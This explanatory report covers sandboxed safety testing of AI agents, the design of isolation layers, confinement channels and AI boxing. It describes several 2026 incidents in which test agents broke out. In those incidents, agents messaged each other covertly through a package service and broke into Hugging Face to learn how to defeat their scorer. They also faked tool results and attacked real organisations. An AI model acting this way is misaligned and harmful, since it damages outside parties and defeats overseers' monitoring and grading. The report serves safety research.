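# Testing a possibly misaligned AI in a sandbox, and what it means when no harmful behaviour is found

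## What a sandboxed safety test is meant to show

Before a company releases an AI system, it usually tests whether the system will do harm. In some tests, testers check for misuse by asking for help with something dangerous and seeing whether the system gives it. In others, they check whether the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows habits that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers have no dependable way to identify such aims by inspecting a neural network, so they mostly watch what the system does. They place it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside, and try to provoke harmful behaviour. If they try hard and find none, they count this as evidence that the system is safe to deploy.

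Deployment means using a system for real tasks, where its actions have real effects. This includes internal use, so a company that sets its newest model to work on its own research code has deployed it, even if no customer has seen it yet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test held just before public release does nothing to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is training it or using it in-house.

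### An agent, a computer and a judge

Suppose a company has built an agent, a language model that can operate a computer on its own by running commands, editing files and sending email. The company wants it to maintain software for customers. Testers set up a computer that looks like a customer's machine, with code, an inbox and a few passwords, and cut it off from everything else. They give the agent ordinary tasks, then less ordinary ones. One task is much easier to finish if the agent switches off a logging program that its instructions tell it to leave alone. During another, the agent finds an email about a plan to replace it the next day. The testing software keeps a transcript of everything the agent observes and does during each task. A judge, either a person or a program, reads the transcript and decides whether it shows harmful behaviour.

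A safety search is an organised attempt to make the agent misbehave, and the people or programs that carry it out are the red team. They look for a harmful input, which is any input, sequence of inputs or situation that would lead the system to act harmfully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes red teams for language models, which test whether a prompt elicits a harmful text, from red teams for agents, which test whether a sequence of inputs across turns, tools and sessions elicits a harmful action. Agents need a sandbox much more than chatbots do because a harmful action does damage when it happens, while a harmful text usually needs a reader who acts on it.

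Language models choose their responses partly at random, so an agent may leave the logging program alone on nine runs and switch it off on the tenth. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to a given input shows the behaviour being tested for. An input's harmfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and a single run without the behaviour is little evidence that the input is harmless.

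Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for running such tests. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. In one published scenario, the auditor plays a hospital administrator who asks a clinical assistant to review a difficult case. The assistant learns from a memo in the patient's files that the administrators monitor its recommendations for cost and shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. It also has the means to disable the monitoring, and the researchers want to see whether it does so before recommending the expensive treatment. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios of this kind on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model under test. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of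 every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for whether models will sabotage AI research.

In Petri, the auditor simulates the tools and their responses, so an email that the tested model "sends" goes nowhere. Other tests give the agent a working computer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that Inspect, the UK institute's own testing framework, treats the system under test as an agent in a sandbox with tools. A working computer makes the test more realistic, but the agent's actions can then have real effects that the sandbox must contain.

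In this report, a "clean result" means that a search ended with no harmful input found, or with none left after repairs. We avoid calling a search "successful" because a red-teamer would use the word when the search found a harmful input, while a product manager would use it when the search found none.

Developers seldom stop when a test finds a failure. They use adversarial training, which means training the system on the inputs that made it fail and then searching for failures again. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a way to improve a system's worst-case performance where a single failure could be catastrophic. If the last search finds nothing, the developer knows only that it has removed the failures it found earlier.

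A clean result also depends on the definition of harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems, such as help with planning crimes. A test of whether anyone can make a system do anything bad is therefore unlikely to come back clean. A clean result is more realistic for a narrower question, such as whether an agent will disable its own monitoring when no one has asked it to.

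Developers want to use clean results in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. What a clean result can contribute to that argument depends on the reasons for expecting the test to be informative.

### Why failures in a test are supposed to cost nothing

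For many uses a developer could skip the search altogether, release the system, watch for mistakes and retrain. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked out when this is good enough in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what happened, and T the number of decisions in all. Then the aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that is aligned throughout, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Take a cost of one dollar at most, a delay of 100 decisions and a million decisions. Constant factors aside, the loss is 100,000 dollars, or ten cents per decision. With four million decisions it is 200,000 dollars, or five cents per decision. The system learns from its mistakes, and the mistakes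 become cheap relative to the work it does. (The mathematics behind this holds for convex loss functions, which neural networks do not have. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for them, but he does not prove it.)

None of this holds if a single decision can be ruinous. When ρ is as large as everything at stake, the bound guarantees nothing, and the developer can't rely on learning from real mistakes because the first could be ruinous. The developer therefore has to find the mistake before it happens.

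Alignment researchers have a formal model for this problem, learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe, in this model, is an outcome that nobody would accept at any frequency above zero. The agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which yields a transcript and a reward between 0 and 1, and during training a judge can say of any transcript whether it is catastrophic. The model comes in two versions. In the online version every episode is real, and one catastrophic transcript means that the whole enterprise has failed. In the batch version the agent first gets a large number of training episodes, and catastrophes in those carry no penalty at all. Only two quantities count: how well the agent performs afterwards, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe afterwards. (Machine learning has the confusing habit of calling this later period "test time". In the vocabulary of sandbox testing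 it is deployment.)

The batch version is essentially the sandbox test. The judge can assess invented situations as well as real ones, so the developer can present the agent with a fake emergency before its actions have real consequences. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult a judge about each action. It therefore makes sense to search for catastrophic behaviour beforehand, add any catastrophic transcripts to the training data, and repeat until the search finds no more.

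The model only makes sense if some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophic transcript, whatever the world does. This would be false if the judge looked only at outcomes, since some possible environment produces a terrible outcome however the agent behaves. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decisions, and call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation we can reasonably expect it to handle.

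A later piece, *Online Learning 2*, sets out an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor's, links it to Christiano's work on catastrophes, and shows why it is useful to test where failures do no harm. It treats the task as a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. During exploration, the learner may choose catastrophic options and see the consequences, because these are simulated or because human overseers merely evaluate them. At deployment, it must settle on an option that almost always avoids catastrophe. If the learner met situations only as often as they occur in real use, it would need an enormous number of trials to notice the rare dangerous ones. Because failures during exploration do no harm, it can look for dangerous situations by drawing its trials from a guess about where the danger lies. If the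 guess has "a grain of truth", meaning roughly that it gives each dangerous input at least some fixed fraction of the weight it deserves, the number of trials needed depends on that fraction and not on how small a risk one will tolerate.

This is a real gain, but the post acknowledges several difficulties. It may be very hard to find a guess with a grain of truth for every option and every input, and it may be hard to know which inputs deployment will bring. If the AI system can escape its training simulation, failures during exploration are no longer acceptable and the procedure does not work. The post gives this last point only one sentence, but everything else depends on it. The sequel, *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, calls the earlier model oversimplified, in part because it separates out the exploration phase so cleanly.

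A sandbox is meant to let testers provoke a harmful action to see whether it occurs. This would be unacceptable in settings where failures during testing have serious consequences. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied systems that learn by acting in an environment where even one serious mistake is intolerable, and proposed having a human overseer ready to intervene during training.

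*Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* argues more generally that people bundle several things together when they talk about training and deployment: whether the system is still changing, whether it is in a sandbox, whether its mistakes have serious consequences, and what inputs it meets. These do not always go together. For example, WebGPT, an early OpenAI model that worked with the live web, had no sandbox while it was still in training. A commenter on the post wanted a separate test phase in which the system no longer changes, failures are acceptable and the sandbox is secure. The post's author agreed that this would be great, but doubted that it is possible for very powerful systems. This was a hunch with little argument behind it, but later events fit it well. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become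 more capable. A month earlier, one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had reached the production infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). An event of this kind, in which a tested system affects something outside its sandbox without authorisation, is a containment failure, whatever its cause.

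### The argument in full

Spelled out, the reasoning from a sandboxed test to a safe release looks like this (the labels are only for convenience):

1. (Containment) Nothing the system does in the test reaches the world outside the sandbox.
2. (Judgement) When the system does something harmful in the test, the judge recognises it.
3. (Coverage) The search covers the situations that deployment will bring.
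4. (Constancy) The system behaves in deployment as it did in the test.

Therefore, if the search finds no harmful behaviour, the system will not act harmfully in deployment, and the search harmed nobody.

If containment fails, the test itself causes harm, however well the red team and the judge have done their work. The inference from a clean result to a safe system depends on the other three conditions, which are judgement, coverage and constancy. If any of these fails, the clean result is misleading. The system may still be harmless, but the test has not shown that it is. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the three, and who treats the doubts as independent, should be only about 73% sure that the test shows what it is meant to show.

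If judgement fails, harmful behaviour in the transcripts is mistaken for good behaviour. This is a greater concern with more capable systems, which may take disastrous actions that look harmless to the person reading the transcript. With present systems, the problems are more ordinary. Anthropic says reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in its scoring category "misaligned behavior", and it found slight evidence that some judge models favour models from their own family. This effect may be small, but a company that uses its own models to judge each other should want to know how large it is.

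Coverage fails when a harmful input exists but the red team never tried it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks produced failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations did not capture. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had seen. This is one model at one company, but it shows directly that use can reveal failures that earlier evaluations missed.

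If constancy fails, the red team tried the right situation but saw behaviour that differs from what the system would do outside the test. The best-known possible cause is evaluation awareness, a system's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. Anthropic accepts that a model can often work out from artificial details that it is in a test, and that the researcher then no longer sees how it behaves in general. For this reason, Anthropic expected Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for traits such as self-preservation in the 2025 Petri results to be slight underestimates.

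A search that finds harmful behaviour depends much less on these premises. One harmful transcript shows that harmful inputs exist, even if the search covered very few of the possible inputs. Interpreting it still requires some assumptions, since an odd test can also bring out odd behaviour. In Petri's scenarios, some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing even when the "wrongdoing" was putting sugar in candy. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models were responding largely to the narrative pattern of the scenario. But the developer can read such a transcript and judge what it shows, whereas a clean result leaves no harmful transcript to examine.

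The premises are also in tension with each other. The obvious way to improve coverage and constancy is to make the test more like real use, and Anthropic has done so with an add-on to Petri that runs tests with the system prompt and surrounding software of an actual deployment. A further step would be to give the agent working tools, real accounts and a live network connection. Each of these makes the agent's behaviour in the test better evidence about its behaviour in deployment, but also gives the sandbox more to contain.

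## How a test sandbox confines an AI system

In most tests of agents, the neural network runs on machines outside the sandbox, often in its developer's data centre. The sandbox is a separate environment where the network's commands take effect. Containment depends on what connects the two and what each can reach.

### One action, from request to effect

In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released a set of sandboxes for Inspect, its testing framework. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request. According to AISI, by June 2026 the AI evaluator METR had built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another evaluator, was building all its new tests with it.

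AISI's technical documentation, *Sandboxing*, includes a small example in which a model has to say whether the current directory contains a file called bar.txt. Inspect starts a fresh sandbox, copies the file into it and sends the question to the model. The model only produces text and can't look in the directory itself, so it replies with a request to use a tool that lists files. This tool is a short program that runs as part of Inspect, outside the sandbox, and passes one command into the sandbox. The sandbox runs the command and returns a list of names. Inspect sends the list to the model, and the model answers "yes". In a long agentic test, this loop may run hundreds of times, and the commands may be whole programs that the model has written.

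AISI considers the separation a security feature, because nothing happens inside the sandbox unless Inspect starts it. But the tools themselves run outside the sandbox, and only the work they hand over happens inside it. A carelessly written tool can therefore act on the tester's own machine, and a web-search tool can reach the internet whatever the sandbox's network settings are. AISI also expects that agents may one day attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and it is considering defences.

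If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last part of the output and still report success, so a judge may read an incomplete transcript without knowing it.

A test also needs an open connection to the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines closed models as models that people can use only through controlled interfaces, such as a developer's chat product or its API (a connection through which other software can call the model). An outside tester of a closed model therefore sends each step of the test to the developer's servers and receives the reply from them. The sandbox's network rules do not cover this traffic.

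### What each layer blocks and what it takes for granted

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to or compromising the machine that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls how the model interacts with external systems, including the internet. A test can be strict on one axis and loose on another. For example, testers need an open network to find out whether malicious web pages can mislead an agent, but they can still run the agent on a very well isolated machine.

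Permissions are the easiest layer to set up. An agent that has no tool for sending email can't send any directly, and an operating system can refuse to let the agent's account open certain files. These limits hold only if the agent cannot obtain a more powerful account. AISI tells testers not to rely on that with an adversarial model, since a capable one may gain root, the account with full administrative powers, inside its sandbox.

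A container gives a group of programs their own files and their own view of the computer. Ordinarily they cannot see the host machine's files or other containers. But containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every request to read a file or open a connection. *Isolation Levels*, METR's guide to its own sandboxes, warns that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. Confinement therefore depends on the kernel having no flaw the agent can use, and on whoever set up the container not having shared too much with it. By default, Inspect blocks containers from writing to folders on the host, but it leaves the tester to check that the host has its security updates.

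A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. This layer therefore depends on the hypervisor being secure. METR also uses gVisor, an ordinary program that stands in for the kernel, so that an attack written for the real kernel reaches gVisor instead. AISI's toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started easily, Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk tests.

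A virtual machine can contain files and have internet access. According to a University of Cambridge guide to one such product, a coding agent inside the machine can reach its project's files, its own container system, anything the user brings in, and the internet, as far as the network policy allows. The agent cannot reach the host's other files or running programs, or any passwords the user has not passed in.

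Network rules determine which outside addresses a sandbox can contact. By default, Inspect generates a configuration with no network access. A tester's custom configuration replaces the generated one completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default. A tester who only wanted to raise the memory limit can therefore accidentally enable internet access by leaving out one line. METR's sandboxes also start with no internet access, and a tester can allow full access or access to named sites only.

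Limiting an agent to a list of approved sites is safe only if those sites are harmless however the agent uses them. Anthropic found that data had left its desktop product Claude Cowork through an approved address that the product needed in order to work. The company now ties traffic to that address to the session's own credentials. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) concludes that approving an address grants access to every function reachable through it. Network rules also can't control traffic that doesn't pass through them. Some developers run tools such as web search and code execution on their own servers, and METR tells its testers to treat switching one on as granting network access.

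The last layer is an air gap, which physically disconnects the machine from every network. This blocks even network routes that somebody opened by mistake, but it doesn't protect against unsafe material that people carry in or out. The model must also be on the disconnected side. An outside tester can arrange this for an open model, whose weights anyone can download, but for a closed model the developer would have to hand over the weights. Inspect supports air-gapped machines if testers fetch all the software beforehand.

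Adding layers of isolation helps only if the outer ones still hold when an inner one fails. Anthropic applies this test to Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained root inside the virtual machine. The other four depend on that kernel, so counting all six as independent barriers would overestimate the protection.

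All these layers depend on being configured correctly. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them relies on the rules' author being honest and does not address mistakes in the rules. He also found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark, so there is little basis for saying which design is best. METR's software partly addresses configuration errors. At its strictest setting, it refuses to run a test if it cannot apply one of its controls, which catches a missing control but not a tester's mistake in approving the wrong site.

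### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote. The program might do its job badly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the output, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the program so that it cannot leak the data.

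Forbidding a program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson calls this total isolation and rejects it as impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead allows a confined program to call other programs if they are also confined or are trusted. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. In a sandbox test, the tester has to trust the hypervisor, Inspect, the model developer's servers and the staff.

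Lampson sorts leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the confined program can write and someone else can read, such as a shared file. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services, which could carry a message in the amount charged. A covert channel is something nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds that a timing channel carries information in when something happens. A covert channel may be very slow, but Lampson points out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

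Lampson's remedy for legitimate and covert channels is masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. For instance, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down until its timing matches what the customer specified, but this is inefficient. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that engineers could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding alternative: accept some leakage and limit how much information can get through.

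Masking can't work for the transcript, which is the most important legitimate channel in a safety test, because the testers would learn nothing if they fixed its contents in advance. They can only limit how much information it carries.

Covert channels are probably a smaller worry in present tests than ordinary network access. A covert channel needs a receiver outside the sandbox, and an agent working alone usually has none. This would be less reassuring where many copies of one model run on the same machines. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and current test systems are much more complex than that.

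### AI boxing, and the people who read the output

In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to AI systems more capable than the people confining them. Confining such a system is often called AI boxing. Yampolskiy treats what the system tells people as a main danger, and sets out levels of communication from unrestricted conversation to none. He suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, so that they never have to rely on an answer they cannot check. Restricting the form of the answer is another way to apply Lampson's limit on capacity, since a yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a page of prose carries thousands.

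In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy ask how developers could build a container for testing a system whose motives and abilities they do not know. The container has to make the test reliable as well as safe, because a system that tampers with its test environment can make the result unreliable even if nothing gets out. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they name three threats: information leaks, cyberattacks from inside the container, and social engineering, which means manipulating people.

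Social engineering is on the list because the people who read the output are a channel to the outside. A tester has a network connection, passwords, colleagues, and often the authority to change the sandbox's settings. The container's network rules do not restrict the tester. If someone acts on a plausible recommendation in a transcript, the tested system has affected the world outside the sandbox, even though every technical layer worked as intended.

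An AI system's output can lead people to act outside the sandbox even if the system doesn't intend it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced through conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient. He made confidential material public and lost his job. Few people think LaMDA was trying to cause this. Text can also spread further than its readers expect. In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal security exercise, and its staff then posted the malicious prompt from the exercise on the company's Slack for discussion. Somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

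The best-known evidence on persuasion comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. From 2002 he played a series of games in which he acted as a boxed AI and a volunteer acted as its gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky could not offer real-world bribes. The gatekeeper won by refusing to let the "AI" out. The players published the result but not the conversation. By his own account, Yudkowsky played five games and won three. The first two games were for small stakes, and the other three were against people who had put up thousands of dollars.

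In these games, some people who were confident they would refuse changed their minds after a few hours of text from an ordinary person. This counts against the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no. But the games do not give a useful success rate. Even if the volunteers had been a random sample, three wins in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and they were not a random sample, because they were already interested in the question. Outsiders cannot check which arguments worked, or whether those arguments depended on its being a game. A gatekeeper who releases an imaginary AI loses some money and perhaps some pride, which is far less than could be lost by releasing a dangerous one.

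There is better evidence that human attention declines with repeated review. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone proves little, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. The users were also not trained testers, but a tester who reads hundreds of transcripts is in a similar position.

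Testers could narrow this channel by having fewer people read the output, or by having a program read it and report only a number. Both would reduce the opportunities for persuasion, but they would also make harmful behaviour harder to recognise, because a person who might have noticed something odd in the transcript would never see it. Improving containment in this way would weaken judgement, another of the conditions on which a clean result depends.

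### Why testers leave connections open

Isolation makes a sandbox less useful, and testers who give up some of it usually have an ordinary reason, most commonly that the agent needs software. A programming task may require the agent to install packages, which programmers normally download from public sites, and METR's guide uses two addresses of the main Python package site as its example of what to allow. Testers could put every package into the sandbox beforehand, but they would have to guess which ones the agent will need. AISI likewise says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need. It built its toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or the file system.

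Realism is another reason to connect a sandbox to outside services. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* says that many of the institute's tests need services it does not control, since the agent may have to browse documentation, work with code repositories or deal with hostile content on the web. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building its own practice networks because the puzzles were too simple and too unlike real networks to test advanced systems well. The practice networks have several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. A practice network can be realistic without connecting to the internet, but somebody has to build and maintain it.

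In what METR calls a human eval, a person works in the sandbox over a remote connection. METR's strictest setting blocks that connection, so human evals run at the looser standard setting. The strictest setting also blocks graphics processors by default, because none of METR's stronger barriers can give the sandbox access to one. If a task needs a graphics processor, the tester can lift the block, but the part of the sandbox that uses it then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel.

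Strong isolation can also slow programs down. A script that launched programs one after another on half a processor averaged about 35 launches a second in METR's most restricted type of virtual machine. It averaged about 410 in the same virtual machine with an open network, because the system did not wait to record each launch there. The difference disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once, so the slowdown depends heavily on the task. Isolation caused a different problem in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The virtual machine that contained the agent also shut out customers' security software, which could no longer monitor the agent's actions. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

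Not every test needs the internet. METR says that most of its tasks run unchanged at the strictest setting, where the sandbox has no internet access unless the tester grants it. But even these sandboxes are filtered rather than sealed in Lampson's sense, because requests and results still travel to and from the model, and people still read the output.

A sandbox can also leak information to the agent inside it. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox that at first had no external network access beyond internal relays to language models. The researchers asked it to find out as much as it could about where it was. It identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information in other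 ways. Because they had told it to look, the experiment did not test whether an agent would do this unprompted. Still, blocking the outside network did not stop the agent from learning who was testing it. Emptying the sandbox may not help either, because an agent can take an empty environment as a sign that it is being tested.

### Whether a sandbox can be sealed at all

The case for sealing is strongest for present systems. An agent may be a new kind of software, but it still acts by reading files, starting programs and opening connections, and engineers have decades of practice in restricting those. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its products held, while the parts it had built itself around them had flaws. This is a company's account of its own products, but it fits a common experience in security, and it gives testers something practical to do: use well-tested components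 and write as little new code around them as possible. In 2025 AISI's main concern was still that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. For an accident-prone agent, a virtual machine with no network is a very good barrier. (Several test environments failed in 2026, which makes accidents look too narrow a concern.)

The opposing view is that no sandbox can confine a system much more capable than its keepers. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge gave an early version of this argument in 1993. In his example, you are locked in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do, so one of their days is about 2,700 years of yours. Vinge had little doubt that in that time you would come up with "helpful advice" that also set you free.

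I find this less conclusive than it sounds, because it depends on the masters wanting advice and acting on it. If they run a short test, accept only yes-or-no answers and then switch the system off, the system has far fewer ways to influence them. Thinking faster also doesn't create a network connection where there is none.

The better argument against sealing is that engineers can check the design of a sandbox, and perhaps even prove things about it, but cannot check in the same way that the machine they built has no channels beyond those in the design. Lampson did not expect anyone to be able to list all the channels. For now, engineers rely on the fact that skilled people have attacked hypervisors for many years and seldom got through. That is decent evidence that a hypervisor will confine an AI system no better at such attacks than those people, but much weaker evidence that it will confine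 one that is considerably better.

A developer can probably seal a test of a current AI system by putting the weights on a disconnected machine, supplying all the software in advance and letting very little information out. A sealed test would suit a narrow question, such as whether the model can solve a given set of problems. But it is a poor test of the software-maintenance agent, which will work with live accounts, packages that change and other people's messages, because it can contain at best imitations of these.

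## Cases in 2026 in which test environments did not hold

In the second half of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their tests had acted against people or companies outside the tests. All three were measuring how well models can attack computer systems, not looking for misalignment. They had switched off the filters that normally block such work so that the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their agents could not reach the internet. AISI's failure was of a different kind, because it had connected its agents on purpose.

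### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which had no direct internet connection but could fetch the software packages the agent needed from a shared internal service.

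The agents could use this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had assumed that the service would only supply packages. Lampson called this kind of path a storage channel. Thousands of agents were running at the same time, so there were many others to read the messages. Flaws in the service also gave the agents a route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used it to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

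OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company had several chances to notice earlier. Agents began leaving each other notes on the service in May. Around the end of that month, an internal team saw some of this, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw its staff had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, because containment still depended on the service having no other flaws.

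Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, before OpenAI knew of the break-in, and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside the company's network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had taken the same credentials. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' return to the internet to connect them with the attack, and might have taken longer if Hugging Face had not announced the incident.

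The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines. They took four private code repositories and some private data. They also misused accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other companies. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, shut down the research model and removed the package service from its research environment. It now requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. It is also extending a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.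 Because OpenAI expanded the monitor after learning what this incident looked like, the claim is weaker evidence of how well it would detect behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI also let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, all supposedly isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

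Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they got that way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked and getting past this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched the check on.

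In trying to fool the scorer, agents also tampered with the evidence. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had faked some of their tools' results. All the cases they found were small trials, though a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true, because a log can accurately record a faked result, but a judge who trusts such a transcript will still be wrong about what the agent did.

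The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact unpublished information. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

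### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The earliest cases dated from April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise and broke into them using simple methods.

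There was no barrier here like the one OpenAI's agents had to defeat, because both companies involved were relying on a restriction that neither had put in place. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic noticed the incidents about three months after the first one. Its staff found all three within a day of starting the review, so the evidence had been in the transcripts and nobody had looked for it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed either.

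In the most serious incident, the model extracted credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, the model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, the model compromised one company's web application.

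Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and to check its vendors more rigorously. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in AI training.

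### Agents that AISI had allowed online

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an older practice network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst was a sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer.

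These agents affected the outside world without authorisation, but they did not escape their virtual machines, and AISI saw none try to break out or attack its systems. AISI had wrongly expected that agents with open internet access would use it only for their task. It had not told them which uses were off limits, because with earlier models it had not been clear that this was necessary.

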